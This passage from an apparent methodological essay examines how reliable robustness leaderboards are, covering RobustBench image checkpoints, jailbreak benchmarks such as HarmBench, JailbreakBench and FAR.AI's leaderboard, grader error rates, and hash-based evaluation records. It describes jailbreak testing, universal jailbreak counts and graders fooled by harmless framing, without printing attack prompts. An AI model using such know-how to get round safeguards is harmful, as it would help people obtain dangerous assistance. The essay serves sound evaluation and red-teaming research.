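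Overestimated defences make the problem much worse. If AutoAttack misses a weakness that should lower one of the ten models' scores by 3 points, that model will almost always come first, with a score of about 73%, and the top score will be about 3 points too high. Testing on new images would not correct this, because AutoAttack would miss the same weakness again.

Three of the five highest AutoAttack scores in the main table belong to the two MeanSparse models and Stable Neural ODE. For all three, the lowest robust accuracy found by any attack is more than 2 points below the AutoAttack score. Among the other 93 defences, only k-Winners-Take-All has such a large gap. Part of the difference may come from closer scrutiny of the top models, since researchers have little reason to design a special attack for a model ranked 60th.

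Choosing models by their scores also affects which checkpoints people reuse. Bai and colleagues used the state-of-the-art RobustBench models of the time as the robust parts of MixedNUTS, and MeanSparse also started from models near the top of the leaderboard. The entries most likely to have inflated scores are therefore also the most likely to become base models and baselines.

### When small errors do little harm

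These errors are often too small to affect broad claims. Bunzel gives a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% for the 98 CIFAR-10 defences. Replacing every AutoAttack score with the best known score would lower that mean by about 0.25 points. The record rose by about 30 points between 2018 and 2024 on either score. Below 16th place, the models are in the same order on both scores except for one pair of neighbours.

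However, the two columns agree partly because they can differ only where a stronger attack has succeeded. Their agreement shows that the known corrections barely affect the lower ranks, but undiscovered errors could still change those ranks.

Rankings stay the same if the gaps between models are much larger than the errors, or if the errors shift every score by about the same amount. Neither condition holds reliably near the top of the CIFAR-10 table. In the top ten, only one of the nine gaps between neighbouring best known scores is larger than a point, and errors from hidden gradients affect some models much more than others. Between 11th and 70th place, the average gap is 0.24 points, so a one-point error would typically move a model by about four places. The ImageNet-C correction also shows that an error in shared test code can change the order of the top two.

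A wrong file among 98 checkpoints would hardly change the mean, but it could invalidate the claimed effect of any method built on it. Someone who uses a single checkpoint therefore can't rely on the average to show that the file is correct.

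## Leaderboards for language models that can change after testing

Anyone who doubts an image classifier's score can often download the checkpoint and test it again. But many leaderboards for language models rank services that run on a company's computers, so outsiders have no file to download, and the company can change the service after the test. Robustness also has a different meaning for these models. It is how reliably a model refuses jailbreaks, which are harmful requests, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, worded to get around its safeguards.

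### What a test of a language model measures

Image attacks have a limit such as 8/255. For language models, as Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, point out, the attacker may send any input at all. Testers therefore run a chosen list of attacks and report the attack success rate. For a harmful behaviour y and attempts x₁ to x_N,

> attack success rate = (1/N) · Σᵢ c( f_T(xᵢ), y )

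where f_T(x) is the first T tokens (pieces of words) of the model's answer, and c is a grader that returns 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if not. As with images, a stronger attack may exist, so the result is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. An image classifier's true class is fixed in advance, but here somebody or something has to read each answer and judge it. The grader is usually another language model.

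Besides the model's weights, the system under test often includes the provider's system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, and filters that block some requests and answers. A new filter can change the score even if the weights stay the same.

A language model's answers to the same prompt can also vary, because chat services usually choose each token at random according to the probabilities the model gives. Most tests instead use greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token. This makes results easier to repeat, but Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that a model can look safe under greedy decoding and still sometimes give harmful answers in ordinary use.

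### How HarmBench and JailbreakBench fix the test

Two benchmarks from 2024 were designed to hold as much of this constant as possible. One of them, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), built its leaderboard on RobustBench's website code and shares some contributors with RobustBench.

| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviours | 510, of which 100 are for development and 410 for testing | 100, plus 100 harmless requests on the same topics |
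| Models in the first release | 33, nine of them closed | 4, two of them closed |
| Decoding | Greedy | Greedy |
| Length of answer | 512 tokens | 150 tokens by default |
| Main grader | A version of Llama 2 13B trained for the task | Llama 3 70B with a fixed prompt |
| Grader's agreement with people | 93.2% | 90.7% |

The length of the answer matters because a model may refuse at first and then comply, or the reverse. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length setting alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30% under the simple text-matching graders used in earlier papers.

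Both groups chose graders with public weights. Mazeika and colleagues warn that closed models "can change under the hood without warning" and may become unavailable within a year. Chao and colleagues found GPT-4 about as accurate as Llama 3 70B but rejected GPT-4 partly for the same reason. Chao and colleagues also forbid submissions from using the benchmark's own grader while searching for jailbreaks, since an attack could otherwise be tuned to exploit the grader's mistakes.

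JailbreakBench also stores the prompts, the model's answers and the grader's verdicts, which it calls artifacts. If a better grader appears, anyone can apply it to the stored answers even after the provider has withdrawn the model, but the stored prompts can be sent again only while the model is still available.

### Updates under the same name

JailbreakBench's results show that a score for a hosted model can quickly go out of date. The automated attack GCG had a 47% success rate on GPT-3.5. After Chao and colleagues released the prompts, its success rate on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, which they attribute to likely safety patches. The software specified a dated version, GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, so if patches did cause the drop, specifying a version did not keep the service's behaviour constant. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI changed the weights, the system prompt or a filter.

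Publishing the prompts made the result easier to check but probably also helped OpenAI block them. Downloaded image checkpoints don't have this problem, because publishing adversarial images doesn't change them.

Public weights remove most of this uncertainty. When Chao and colleagues ran models with public weights through a commercial hosting service instead of on their own machines, attack success rates differed by at most 1 to 3%. They record the date of each evaluation and whether the model ran locally or through a service.

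Repeated testing can reveal drift only if the test stays the same. In the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) from the security company F5, where higher scores are better, GPT-5.5's score rose from 65.35 to 78.47 in July 2026. The score of Qwen3.5-397B, whose weights are public, also rose, by 3.55 points. OpenAI might have strengthened GPT-5.5 without renaming it, but changes to the test or the hosting could explain both increases. An earlier edition of the board, CalypsoAI's *Model Leaderboard*, reported that a new set of attacks had lowered average scores by 12.5%. Testing one unchanged local model in every round would help separate changes in the test from changes in the services.

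### Graders that disagree

A grader can do much better on one set of answers than on another. HarmBench's grader agreed with people on 93.2% of its own validation examples but only 78.3% of the 300 examples that Chao and colleagues used. Many of its extra mistakes were false alarms on harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measures two kinds of error. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models used as graders had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The measured score follows from these two numbers:

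> measured success rate = true success rate × recall / precision

If 40% of the answers are truly harmful, Gao's classifier would label about 47% of all answers harmful. A chat model with a precision of 0.9 would label 29% harmful if its recall were 0.65, but under 3% if its recall were 0.06, which would make a weak model look almost perfectly safe. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful answer also reversed the chat models' labels at least 57% of the time.

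*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a grader's resistance to manipulation depended heavily on both its model and its instructions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites evidence that graders are overconfident, and more so on jailbroken answers or answers from unfamiliar models, which are the kinds of answers that new attacks and defences produce.

Beyer and colleagues compared HarmBench's grader with another common one, StrongREJECT, on 5,269,564 answers from 25 models under ten attacks. The attack success rates from the two graders differed by up to 25 points for some attacks and up to 24 points for some models. Because the difference is uneven, the choice of grader can change the rankings.

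False alarms also build up when an attack gets many tries. Suppose a model never complies and the grader wrongly marks 2% of its refusals as successes, independently each time. After 100 tries, the chance of at least one recorded success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Beyer and colleagues therefore want papers to report single-try and many-try results separately and to check apparent successes by hand.

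### Small prompt sets and unrecorded settings

Even with a perfect grader, measured success rates would be quite uncertain because the prompt sets are small. Beyer and colleagues report that common sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that some papers use subsets of only 40 or 50. With 75 successes on 150 prompts, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. The standard error is about 4.1 percentage points, eight times that of a 50% score on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

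One of their examples is a paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI that compared the company's o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Beyer and colleagues estimate from a chart that the automated grader counted 274 of 313 answers as safe for o1 and 247 for Claude. Chance would rarely produce such a gap (p ≈ 0.004). When people graded the answers, the models scored 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p ≈ 0.38). A paired comparison might give different p-values, but the grader would still have underrated Claude much more than o1. Beyer and colleagues still consider the OpenAI paper's overall findings sound, because it also used larger internal datasets.

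Technical settings add more variation. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on the same public weights, Llama 3.1 8B, under several reasonable set-ups. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% without the system prompt. Storing the weights at lower numerical precision reduced the success rate from 77% to 71%. Each run used 100 prompts, so chance may account for some of the smaller gaps. But a provider could also lower the precision to save money, and its customers might not know.

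Beyer and colleagues recommend full datasets, several graders and a manual check of perhaps 100 answers. They also give reasons for using small sets. With its default settings, GCG needs 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt, and 50 prompts can be enough to show that an attack nearly always works. This is a good reason to test new ideas on small sets, but not to use them for ranking models a few points apart on a leaderboard.

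### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI launched a leaderboard for the safeguards of leading hosted models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on harmful requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. The team tested 1,500 jailbreaks, including 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 chosen by an expert. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain. To save money, the team tried each jailbreak on a few requests first and ran only the promising ones on the full set.

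| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert's choices | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. For the last two models, they are statistical lower bounds, because zero successes in 1,000 random draws are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, several hundred thousand of the more than 100 million possible combinations of techniques could still work. The tests also excluded attacks that adjust to a model's responses. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, warns that a model without a universal jailbreak "is not certified secure".

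The launch statement also describes the conditions as identical, which is nearly true. Every model received the same jailbreaks and requests through its provider's programming interface, and the same graders scored the answers. The maximum answer length was 128,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 30,000 for Grok 4.5 and 8,192 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues saw possible truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases at the lowest limit, so the different limits probably had little effect. Reasoning levels, which control how long a model works on a problem before answering, also varied.

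The report identifies each model by product name, reasoning level and week of testing. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in the week of 29 June and the other three models in the week of 13 July, but the summary dates all the results to the later week. If Google changed its filters between those weeks, Gemini's results describe an older version of the service than the summary's date suggests. FAR.AI plans to add new models as they appear and to revise the method periodically, but it does not mention retesting models already listed.

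A new version of a model can be better in one area and worse in others. Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks for biology among the expert's choices, and Grok 4.5 had none. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had a similar number or more. Citing only "Grok" is therefore as ambiguous as citing a robust image classifier only by its architecture.

The leaderboard's graders all use GPT-5.4-mini, another hosted model, so its provider could change or retire it too. On 600 answers labelled by people, the graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If they missed the same share of every jailbreak's successes, one that truly worked on 90% of the requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold, and would not count. In biology they missed 33%, so even a jailbreak that worked on every request would usually fall short. The ten jailbreaks found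 for Grok 4.3 show that the miss rate must vary between jailbreaks. Still, a count of zero is weaker evidence of good safeguards in biology than in cyber, where the graders missed 11.4%.

Timm and colleagues argue that these errors do not affect the comparison between models. The miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 were close, at 24.7% and 23.0%. But Gemini was the only one of the table's four models included in the check, and the Claude and GPT models that were checked rarely complied, so there were few successes to miss. Grading errors probably cannot explain the gap between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and none. A smaller gap in future, such as 18 versus 25, would need better evidence.

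### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

The clearest public case of a mismatch between a ranked model and a released one comes from LMArena, which measures user preference, not robustness. People compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. When Meta released the weights of its language model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison, advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version".

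LMArena first ranked a version of Meta's Llama 4 that people could not download. Meta's materials described it as "optimized for conversationality", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. It ranked second. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that it dropped to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style, such as the length and formatting of answers. LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April (The Decoder, 2025). The 30-place difference may exaggerate the gap in quality, because neighbouring models often had very close scores.

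A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that LMArena had not expressly forbidden customised models and that the entry's full name, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, included the word "Experimental". But readers could not tell from the entry that the result did not apply to the free download. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear that the model was customised. It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and promised to update its policies.

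The votes may have been correct for the model that received them, but the mistake was attributing the score to a different model. The same thing would happen if RobustBench tested one checkpoint and offered another for download. Outsiders could show that the two models differed because Meta had released the standard version's weights. If both versions had been available only through a hosted service, outsiders would have had to rely on the provider to say which one LMArena had ranked.

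### What can be re-run, by whom and for how long

The same questions have quite different answers for the three kinds of model:

| | Image classifier with a public checkpoint | Language model with public weights | Hosted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What identifies it | Checkpoint and loader code | Weights, prompt format, system prompt and decoding settings | Product name, settings and test date |
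| Who can re-run the test | Anyone with the file and a graphics processor | Anyone with the weights, the attack prompts and enough computing power | Customers with the attack prompts, while the service stays the same |
| For how long | As long as a copy of the file and working software survive | The same, if the grader also survives | Until the next update, often with no notice |
| Normal difference between runs | About 0.05 points under AutoAttack | Up to 1–3% between hosting methods in JailbreakBench | Unknown, because the service may have changed |
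| Testing with a new attack | On the original file | On the original weights | Only on the current service |
| Checking the grading later | Compare with the fixed true class | Grade stored answers again | Grade stored answers again |

RobustBench requires authors to share their checkpoints, so at least its maintainers have a file to test again. Only the provider of a hosted model can rebuild the system as it was when tested, and only if it kept the weights, system prompt, filters and settings. A customer who gets a different result a month later cannot tell whether the provider updated the system or the first test contained a mistake.

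Safety concerns also limit re-runs. FAR.AI withholds details of the successful jailbreaks from the public and offers the full report on request to governments, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers. This precaution is sensible because the prompts could help people cause serious harm, but it means most readers could not repeat the test even on the day of publication.

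## Records that tie a score to the exact files tested

RobustBench's maintainers tested a particular file for each score, but an outsider who downloads a checkpoint has no quick way to confirm that it is the same file. Publishing a record with each score could mostly solve this problem, and software could write nearly all of the record. Readers still could not tell from it how the authors trained the model.

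### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, which Madry's group used for the MNIST challenge, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible strings, so two different files are extremely unlikely to share one by accident, and nobody knows a practical way to make two that do.

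People can construct two different files with the same hash under MD5, an older hash function. An MD5 hash still catches a damaged download or an accidental replacement, but not a deliberate swap by someone who prepared both files in advance.

A matching hash shows that a checkpoint file has not changed since the hash was recorded, but not which code produced it. For example, a group could train a model with one weight decay, publish training code with another, and publish a correct hash of the checkpoint. The hash would match even though the published code could not have produced the file. Retraining with the right code would not normally give a matching hash either, because the new weights would differ.

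A hash also can't be used to detect mistakes made before it was recorded. If the authors sent the maintainers the wrong checkpoint, that file would still match its recorded hash. A mismatch can also be a false alarm, because saving the same weights again in PyTorch can change the file's bytes, and therefore its hash, without changing the model.

### What a complete record would contain

The loader and attack code need identifiers too. Most research code is in Git, a system that stores successive snapshots called commits. Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents and history, so the identifier always refers to the same code. A version label such as v0.1 is less reliable, because a maintainer can move it to another commit.

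| Item in the record | Mismatch it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the checkpoint | Replaced, damaged or mislabelled file | Faulty loader code, or different training code |
| Commit of the loader code | Later changes to the architecture or normalisation | Mistakes already in that commit |
| Commit and settings of the attack code | Another AutoAttack version or perturbation limit | An attack too weak for the model |
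| Software versions and type of processor | Differences in rounding or image resizing | Mistakes common to all versions |
| Image identifiers and preprocessing | Another test subset, or an extra crop | Test images that were also in the training data |
| Random seeds | Small gaps due to chance | Weaknesses that the attack misses with every seed |
| Each image's predicted class before the attack | Another model with the same clean accuracy | Faults that matter only under attack |
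| Each image's result after the attack | Which images account for a changed score | Adversarial examples that the attack never found |
| Hash of the base model, for derived models | Which entries need rechecking after a fault in the base | Whether the added method helps |

The record would be more useful if it included the altered images. For example, RobustBench's WideResNet-28-10 entry by Gowal and colleagues classifies 8,948 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly before AutoAttack and 6,280 afterwards, so the attack succeeded on 2,668 images. Anyone who had the altered versions could check that each stays within 8/255 of the original and run each through the model once. If the model still misclassified all of them, its robust accuracy could not exceed 62.80%. This check would take seconds instead of half a day.

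The same images would help to identify the checkpoint. Croce and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer strongly between robust models, so many of the images would also fool a different robust network, but that network would be very unlikely to fail on all 2,668.

No such shortcut exists for the 6,280 images that survived, because another attack might still succeed on them.

### What RobustBench keeps

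RobustBench already keeps part of this record. The loader code is public and has a Git history, the software requirements pin the PyTorch and torchvision versions, and Croce and colleagues publish the identifiers of the 5,000 ImageNet test images. They also publish a file that breaks down the CIFAR-10 common-corruption scores by corruption type and severity.

The JSON record's largest omissions are the checkpoint hash and the results for each image. Croce and colleagues give no hash in the software guide either, so users have nothing there to compare with a downloaded file. The record also lacks fields for the seeds and the commits of the loader and attack code. The fixed requirements describe what a new user should install, which may differ from what the maintainers had installed when they tested an older entry.

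Moving the checkpoints to Hugging Face, whose repositories use Git, would help only if the loader code requested each file from a particular commit, so that later uploads would not affect the download. Without a commit, the request would be no safer than a Google Drive link. Even a request that names a commit fails if the owner deletes the repository.

Storing each checkpoint's hash in the loader code works with any host. The software would hash each download and stop with an error if the result did not match the stored hash. If the original link died, anyone with an old copy could show that it was the right file. The maintainers could therefore fix most of the problem by adding one line per checkpoint, without leaving Google Drive.

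The loader for SecML's model collection (Melis, *Source code for secml.model_zoo.load_model*) looks for a file on the repository branch that matches the installed version, and its download function accepts an MD5 hash. MD5 offers poor protection against a dishonest author, but it is good enough to catch most of the mistakes that affect robustness checkpoints.

### An audit in order of cost

An auditor should start with the tests that take the least effort, since a failure in one of them can make the later ones pointless. The table applies this order to the entry by Gowal and colleagues, for the case where a full record exists. Without one, an auditor would have to skip the hash comparison and the third step.

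| Step | Time | Expected result | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hash | Seconds | The same 64 characters | Any character differs |
| 2. Clean accuracy | Probably under a minute | 8,948 of 10,000 correct | The count is off by more than a few images |
| 3. Stored predictions on 300 images | Seconds | The same predicted classes | More than one or two differ |
| 4. Short attack on 500 images | About three minutes | At least as many survivors as under AutoAttack | It fools the model on more than a few recorded survivors |
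| 5. Full AutoAttack | 11.8 hours on one Tesla V100 | About 62.8% | The score is off by more than 0.1 points |
| 6. Adaptive attack | No standard time | 62.76% or slightly less | Robust accuracy falls clearly below that |
| 7. Retraining | Several full training runs | Scores close to the original | The gap exceeds the normal spread between runs |

If the file's hash differs from the recorded one, the auditor should first ask the maintainers which file they tested. The two files might still contain the same weights saved twice, which the auditor can check by comparing the weights directly. If the weights differ, every later result would be for a different model from the one the maintainers tested.

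Measuring clean accuracy tests the loader code and the checkpoint together. If the hash matches but the clean accuracy doesn't, the likely cause is the loader code, the preprocessing or the software versions. The third step catches models that happen to have the same clean accuracy. If two models gave different classes for 5% of images, the chance of seeing no difference in a random sample of 300 would be 0.95³⁰⁰, or about 1 in 5 million. If they differed on only 1% of images, the chance would be about 5%, so comparing two checkpoints from the same training run might require a larger sample.

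In the guide by Croce and colleagues, two of AutoAttack's attacks took 17.0 seconds on 50 images with another WideResNet-28-10. At that rate, the short attack would take a little under three minutes on 500 images. Without the stored results, the auditor can only compare a score on 500 images with a published score on 10,000. The standard error of the smaller sample is about 2.2 points, so a 3-point fault could go unnoticed. The stored results let the auditor compare the same 500 images, which removes this sampling error.

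The short attack is weaker than AutoAttack, so it should rarely fool the model on images that the model classified correctly throughout the full test. If it repeatedly does, the earlier evaluation probably used different settings or a different model. If the model classifies far more images correctly under the short attack than under AutoAttack, the auditor should check how the short attack calculates gradients and applies its perturbation limit.

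A full AutoAttack run is worth doing only after these checks. Random seeds would rarely explain a 0.1-point difference, and the re-run is complete once the scores match.

The adaptive attack tests how robust the model is. No published running time applies, because a person or an AI agent first has to study the defence. This entry is a conventional adversarially trained network, and its authors' additional attack fooled it on only four more images, so there may be little left to find. For a derived model with an unusual component, this step should come before the full AutoAttack run. MeanSparse's WideResNet-94-16 would pass step 5 and fail step 6. If an adaptive attack eliminates a method's claimed gain, there is no reason to retrain the model.

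Retraining is the only step that tests whether the published code can produce a model like the released one. It takes a lot of computation because adversarial training attacks every training image each time the image is used. With a 10-step attack, each weight update needs about 11 forward and backward passes instead of one. The auditor would also need several runs to measure how much results normally vary.

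### The AI Security Institute and EvalEval

Language-model evaluation has moved further towards shared records. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 22 September 2026) presents joint work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced AI models, and EvalEval. EvalEval is a research coalition hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the nonprofit EleutherAI, according to the coalition's *Introducing Evaluation Cards*.

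AISI and EvalEval have each built part of the necessary software. AISI develops Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations, and counted more than 240 contributors to it in June 2026. EvalEval launched a shared format and database for results in February 2026. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the format and a program that converts Inspect's logs into it.

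Each record is a JSON file about one evaluation run. It lists who ran the test and whether they also developed the model, which model they tested and through which service or software, the generation settings, and what each score means. Unknown settings are left blank rather than filled with a default. An optional second file holds the prompts, answers and scores for individual test items. The main record stores that file's checksum, hash algorithm and row count, so a reader can detect whether the file has been changed or shortened.

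This checksum covers only the results. The format identifies a model by its name and developer, and the fields that Batzner and colleagues describe do not include a hash of its weights. A contributor could add one under additional details, but the format does not require it. This is the format's main weakness in dealing with mismatched checkpoints. A hash would not help with hosted models, but it could help with the many language models whose weights are public.

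The Inspect converter can replace a general model name, such as GPT-4o-mini, with the dated version, `gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18`, if the log contains it. It also copies the software versions, and for each test item it can keep a hash, the reason the answer ended and any error messages. In one record in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore*, the organisation Arcadia Impact tested Grok 2 on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with Inspect version 0.3.87 and measured an accuracy of 3.8%.

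### What item-level records revealed

Batzner and colleagues tested the value of item-level records by reproducing results from HELM, Stanford University's evaluation framework. They ran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the score for each item with the official one. On one benchmark, their run and the official run used different test examples despite following the same procedure, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official answers from the Pythia models were empty and scored zero, while the reproduction produced non-empty answers with low scores.

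An average would have hidden both causes, because the empty answers look like a weak model and the changed examples look like random variation. Some small differences remained unexplained even with the records, and Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that missing details about how a model was run can make the exact cause impossible to find.

Item-level records can also help with hosted models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model of item difficulty to results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They report that this method can detect when a provider has changed the model behind an interface. On several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate the full score at 1–3% of the usual cost, so frequent rechecks would be affordable.

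### How far the format has spread

By 4 May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. IBM helped to build it, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, and EvalEval uses the data in its Evaluation Cards.

The totals make adoption look deeper than it is. About 71% of the runs came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. In about 98% of rows, the service that ran the model was missing or marked as unknown. Even when each of the 31 source formats is weighted equally, only 23% of rows on average gave the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The database has collected many old scores, but putting them in a common format cannot recover details that were never recorded.

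The format works best for tests of single text models, and Batzner and colleagues do not list RobustBench among the source organisations. RobustBench's results would fit fairly easily, because the item-level format already covers classification. The perturbation limit, attack version and checkpoint hash could go under additional details until the format has dedicated fields for them.

### Corrections that keep the old value

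A leaderboard that updates a score without explanation, as RobustBench did for Sehwag2021Proxy, makes earlier papers hard to check. Every Eval Ever instead makes records permanent once accepted and publishes corrections and retractions separately. It also keeps conflicting results, such as scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the language model LLaMA 65B on the same knowledge test. The scores differ because two groups used different evaluation software, and their records show this difference.

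A robustness leaderboard could give every entry a dated history. In this invented example, the checkpoint never changes:

| Date | Checkpoint hash begins | Loader commit begins | Attack | Robust accuracy | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 9f2c | a41e | AutoAttack | 61.40% | First evaluation |
| 10 May | 9f2c | b07d | AutoAttack | 63.10% | Loader code had left out a layer |
| 2 September | 9f2c | b07d | AutoAttack and adaptive attack | 58.90% | Stronger attack |

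The reasons given for the two corrections let readers tell them apart. A reader who finds 61.40% in an April paper can see that the number came from faulty loader code. A June paper that quotes 63.10% used the right model and the best evidence then available, but its score is now out of date.

If the authors upload new weights, the leaderboard should create a new entry instead of adding a fourth row. The old scores would still be true of the old file, and other groups may have built models on it. The maintainers could use the hash of each base model to find those derived models and notify their authors. Papers could then cite an entry and the date of its score, which would have prevented the confusion over the two versions of MeanSparse's RaWideResNet-70-16.

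### Cost, licences and volunteer labour

Storage space is a weak reason not to keep these records. Two predicted classes for each of 10,000 images take about 20 kilobytes. At full numerical precision, the 2,668 altered images for the entry by Gowal and colleagues would take about 33 megabytes, and those for the undefended network about 117 megabytes. At 117 megabytes per row, all 99 rows of the main table would need less than 12 gigabytes, which would have fitted easily into the unused space on the maintainers' 2021 storage plan.

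Computing time is a bigger problem for old entries. Re-running the 76 models in the CIFAR-10 Model Zoo at 11.8 hours each would take roughly 37 days on one Tesla V100, though running times vary between models. New entries would need no additional runs, since the maintainers already run AutoAttack and would only have to save more of its output. Sharing that output could also save others money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the evaluations in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

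Some files have restrictive licences, but the maintainers can still publish their hashes. Most Model Zoo checkpoints have the permissive MIT licence, while some have licences that forbid commercial use. A hash does not reveal the weights, so the maintainers could publish one even for a private checkpoint, and anyone who later received the file could check that it matches. Altered ImageNet photographs are harder to share because users have to obtain the originals themselves under that dataset's licence. The maintainers could publish only the change to each pixel, which users would add to their own copies.

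The most serious objection for a project that depends on volunteers is the labour required. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests built on AISI's framework, shows how much organisation this work can need. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), Abbas, Waggoner and Olive describe volunteers working in five-week groups, with one manager for every five to ten engineers. AISI now pays Arcadia Impact to maintain the collection, according to Jay, its head of technology and standards.

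RobustBench could avoid much of this work by having its `benchmark` function record the hash, commits, software versions, seeds and image results. People would enter only what the function cannot determine, such as the paper's title. Automatic checks could reject incomplete submissions, as they already do for Every Eval Ever. Somebody would still have to investigate discrepancies and decide which score to correct, and RobustBench would probably need funding for that.
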